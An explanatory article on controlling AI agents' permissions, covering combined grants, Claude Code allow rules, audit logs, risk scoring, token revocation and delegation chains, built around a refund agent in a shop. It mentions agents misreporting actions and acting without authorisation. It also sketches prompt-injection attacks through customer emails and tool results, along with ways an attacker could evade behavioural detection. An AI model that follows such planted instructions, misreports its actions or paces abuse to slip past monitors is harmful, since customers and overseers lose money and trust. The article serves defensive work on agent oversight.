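Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad role for reading, because that is quick and the agent only has to find problems. Later the team wants the problems fixed too, so the agent needs permission to make changes. The team then grants broader access than it intended instead of designing a new role.

Suppose the shop lets its customer-service agent correct mistyped customer email addresses. A month later, another approver lets it send password-reset links. Each permission saves staff time, but together they let a stranger take over a customer's account by tricking the agent into changing the email address and then sending a reset link to it.

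Neither approver made an obvious mistake, since each judged a single permission. But a new permission can combine with every permission the agent already has. An agent with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five permissions make 10 pairs and fifteen make 105. A sixteenth adds 15 more, which an approver can't assess if they see only the request.

The approver therefore needs a list of everything the agent can already do in every system. Microsoft also recommends using software to analyse combined permissions and requiring a new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes writing permission rules as code so a company can check the combined effect of many grants before it deploys them.

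Microsoft has started to build such checks into Entra under the name Dynamic Permissions. Bradley (2026), in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, describes trying an early version on November 17. The tool looks for excessive permissions and lets an administrator list pairs of roles that no single account may hold. But the early version didn't support many types of resource, and some applications returned "Unable to check". An empty list of findings is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no excess access. Each rule covers two roles within one resource, so it seems unable to describe a dangerous combination that spans two systems or needs three permissions.

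### Allow rules in Claude Code

Individual users accumulate permissions too. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives.

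Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost any code. Otherwise, about half did.

A developer who wants the agent to run one harmless test script can easily end up adding an interpreter rule, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". The agent can then write a new program that deletes the project or uploads it to a website, and run it without asking for permission.

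Auto mode suspends such rules so that its classifier still checks the commands, but it leaves them in the settings file. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, so the developer still has to find and delete them. Narrower rules would also have no effect in the 25% of interactive sessions that users start with permission checks bypassed.

Every few months, a company could delete its developers' broadest allow rules and suggest narrow replacements. This would be better than deleting all the rules. Developers would presumably rewrite only the ones they still needed, but the extra prompts might push more developers to bypass the checks.

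### What a record should hold

If the shop's agent makes a bad refund, an investigator has to connect the payment to the decision that allowed it. An invented record might hold the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | On February 26, the head of customer service asks for the agent to join the refund group |
| Reason | 140 customers are waiting for refunds |
| Approver | The payments manager's deputy, then a security reviewer |
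| Scope | Up to $50 per refund, to the original card, until May 30 |
| Action taken | On April 3, the agent refunds $48 for a vase reported broken |
| Result | The payment went through, but the courier's photo shows the vase intact |

The first four entries would normally come from the access system, and the last two from the payment system and the agent's software, so the entries have to be linked. Microsoft recommends an identifier that connects the agent's decision to the tool it called, the change that followed, the role the agent used and any user it was acting for.

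According to Microsoft, a log of only the model's written answers is useless for an investigation because it leaves out the tool calls and what the other systems authorised. For example, the shop's agent could write that it had issued a refund when the payment system had rejected the refund.

OpenAI keeps much fuller logs for Codex, which record users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the network connections the sandbox allowed or denied. Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but defenders still have to work out why.

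When security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs to find the original request, the tools Codex used, the approvals and any network block. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. For example, if Codex sent a file to an unfamiliar website, the agent could check the logs for whether the developer had asked for the upload and who or what had approved it.

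OpenAI gives no figures for how often the triage agent is right. Instructions planted in a tool result could reach the agent through the logs, so leaving the conclusion to people is sensible. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or prompts, which can show where a limit is too tight.

Such detailed logs create a privacy problem because prompts and tool results can contain passwords or customers' data. The shop should limit who can read the logs, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

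### How many organisations can audit their agents?

Many organisations have no complete record of what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they had let AI make decisions and take actions that a person had to approve a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

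The 70% could include organisations that stopped requiring approval for only one kind of action. But 70% and 51% add up to 121%, so if both describe the whole sample, at least 21% of organisations had handed over such decisions without being able to audit every action.

When the question was broader, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems. So at least 35% of respondents said this without being able to audit every action. An approver should ask a team for the record of one particular action rather than ask whether it can see what its agent does.

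Illumio, which published the survey, sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding weak limits. The respondents came from 10 markets, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. In the past year, 26% had found that an AI tool or agent connected to systems without security approval, and 24% had found that AI produced or triggered an unauthorised action. Organisations with poor records may have missed other cases.

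The survey also suggests why broad access persists. Although 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named a defined set of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations intend to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". An end date on the first grant would at least set a date for tightening access.

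### Tightening access during a task

Expiry and renewal work over weeks or months, which is too slow if an agent goes wrong in the middle of a task. Abdo (2026) announced new Microsoft controls for agents on October 19 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that access that was appropriate when an agent started may become inappropriate if it encounters untrusted material or moves beyond its assignment.

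Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes controls that give each agent a risk score. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent might first lose permission to change data but keep permission to read it. The system can also hold higher-impact actions until a person approves them. At the highest scores, it isolates or stops the agent.

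Suppose a customer's email misleads the shop's agent into sending refunds to a new card. The payment system rejects several attempts and the agent's score rises. The shop could remove the refund permission but let the agent keep looking up orders, so other customers still get answers and the agent can report which refunds it started.

But read access isn't always the safer permission to leave in place. If the email had told the agent to collect customers' addresses and send them to a stranger, removing the refund permission wouldn't help. The shop would need to stop the agent from reading the addresses or sending messages. If the shop can't tell what the attacker wants, it should stop the agent completely.

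Microsoft also plans to have other AI agents investigate changes in the score. Riley says these agents can recommend restrictions or apply them without waiting for a person, while people control the policy and approval rules. Letting software withdraw access is easier to justify than letting it grant access, because withdrawing the refund permission by mistake makes some customers wait until morning, while granting it by mistake may lose the shop money. In Illumio's survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke permissions unsupervised, but this doesn't show how many would accept automatic withdrawal alone.

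Someone could deliberately trigger an automatic withdrawal, for instance to disable an agent that looks for fraud. People also need a quick way to regain access after a mistake, as OpenAI's faulty removal of verified access showed.

These are mostly descriptions of how Microsoft intends the controls to work. Bradley notes that the new page in Entra doesn't by itself demonstrate the whole process. Before relying on the feature, a company should test whether a harmless agent's access changes during a task.

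### Blocking an agent because of its risk

Entra can also block an agent's account. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection, the system learns an agent's normal activity and looks for departures from it, such as using unfamiliar resources, signing in unusually often, or trying to reach something without authorisation. It also looks for sign-ins on behalf of a user whose own account is at risk, and for activity that matches known attacks.

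A company can then set a policy that blocks risky agents from reaching resources or other agents. If an administrator confirms that an attacker has compromised an agent, Entra sets the agent's risk to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents.

Ordinary events can resemble an attack. The shop's refunds may surge after Christmas, or an agent may keep trying to use a grant that has just expired. An administrator who marks such an alert as "safe" tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the alert clears the risk but lets Entra flag the same pattern next time. This is usually better, since next month's surge may be a real attack.

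An attacker who issues false refunds at the agent's normal pace may not trigger an alert. Microsoft also lists all these detections as "offline", meaning Entra makes them after the activity rather than at sign-in. They can stop an attack that lasts for days, but probably not the first false refund.

The cost of the delay is roughly

loss = loss per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours for withdrawal to take effect)

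The last delay exists because agents use tokens, digital passes that other services accept for a limited time. Disabling the agent's account stops it from getting new tokens, but a service that doesn't check with the access system may accept an old one until it expires. Suppose an agent issues 20 false $50 refunds an hour, costing the shop $1,000 an hour. If staff take six hours to notice and another to decide what to do, and the last token works for one more hour, the shop loses $8,000. Shortening the token's life to five minutes would save about $900, while noticing after one hour would save $5,000.

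A cap of 100 refunds a day would limit the loss to $5,000 even if nobody noticed until the evening, because a cap set in advance applies during all three delays.

Microsoft advises companies to build a fast shutdown that cancels existing tokens as well as passwords, and to have every service check the agent's permission on each call. It also warns against sharing one credential among several agents, because that makes withdrawing access slow and incomplete.

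### Cancelling permissions along a chain of agents

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. The shop's agent could ask a helper to investigate a lost parcel, and the helper could ask the courier's agent for the delivery record. If the shop withdraws access only from its own agent, the other two may still hold working tokens.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an agent handing over part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, and that a separate rule should determine which permissions it may pass on at all. It also proposes that software should immediately cancel active tokens along the whole delegation chain if the agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

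To do this, the shop needs a record of which agent gave which permission to which other agent, which is feasible inside one company but harder across several. According to the paper, an agent may not want to reveal its own suppliers to its client, and the courier's system would also have to accept the shop's cancellation. Short-lived tokens would help. If each helper's token expires after ten minutes and only the shop can renew it, the shop can end the access by not renewing the token.

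Cancelling a whole chain could also interrupt a lot of harmless work because of one false alarm. The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how often that would happen.

### When access ends halfway through a change

Suppose an agent marks an order as refunded and then sends the payment. If the shop withdraws the agent's access between those steps, the record will show a refund that the customer hasn't received. If the agent sends the payment first, it may lose access before recording it, and a clerk who later finds no record of the refund may pay it again.

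Staging the work can prevent this. The agent prepares both steps as a draft, and a separate program with its own permission carries out both or neither. This is straightforward when both changes happen in one database. If an outside payment company sends the money, the shop can attach a unique reference to each refund and have the payment company reject a second payment with the same reference. Staff can then safely retry anything unfinished.

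Rollback means restoring the state before the change, such as an earlier version of a file or database record. A payment or email that has left the company usually needs a compensating action instead, such as asking the customer to return the money. Microsoft recommends practising both for likely failures, such as an agent creating a large batch of unwanted support tickets, and practising how to disable the agent. Once the agent has lost its permission, it can't correct its own mistakes, so the company needs to give that permission to someone else beforehand.

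The best moment to withdraw access depends on the work. The shop can stop its agent immediately, because a clerk can sort out one unfinished refund in a few minutes. An agent halfway through reorganising the live order database may do more harm by stopping than by reaching the next safe point, unless each further step is destructive.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that software can automatically give a failed task to another agent if the task's effects are reversible, but should stop or ask a person if the task is critical and irreversible. That rule needs an exception for suspected attacks, because if a customer's email misled the first agent, the second will read the same email and may be misled too.

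### Signs that a release was a mistake

The most direct measure is how much harm the old block would have prevented. The shop could rate each harmful refund on Anthropic's scales for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The second scale helps show whether the permission or the instruction was at fault. The shop should grade a random sample of refunds as well as those that triggered an alert, so that it can also find harm the alerts missed.

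It can then compare the results with the approver's expectation of about ten errors a month in the earlier example. If errors occur independently at that rate, about one month in 12 will have 15 or more, so a count that high is a reason to look more closely. Fewer than one month in 250 will have 20 or more, so at that point the shop should suspend the permission while it investigates.

A single serious event can be enough to withdraw a grant, without any statistics. If the agent pays a card that wasn't used for the order, a limit the approver relied on has failed, even if the payment was only $5.

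A release can be a mistake even if it causes no losses. If the agent hasn't issued a refund above $20 in 90 days, the $50 limit is higher than it needs to be. If customers wait as long for their money as they did before, the shop has accepted a risk for no benefit. If a security reviewer discovers in April that the refund group has been able to pay any card since March, the approval was wrong when the deputy gave it, even if the agent has behaved well.

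The shop should choose these thresholds and name the person who will act on them when it grants the permission. Otherwise the customer-service team, which no longer has to deal with a pile of refund notes, will have a strong reason to explain away the twentieth error.
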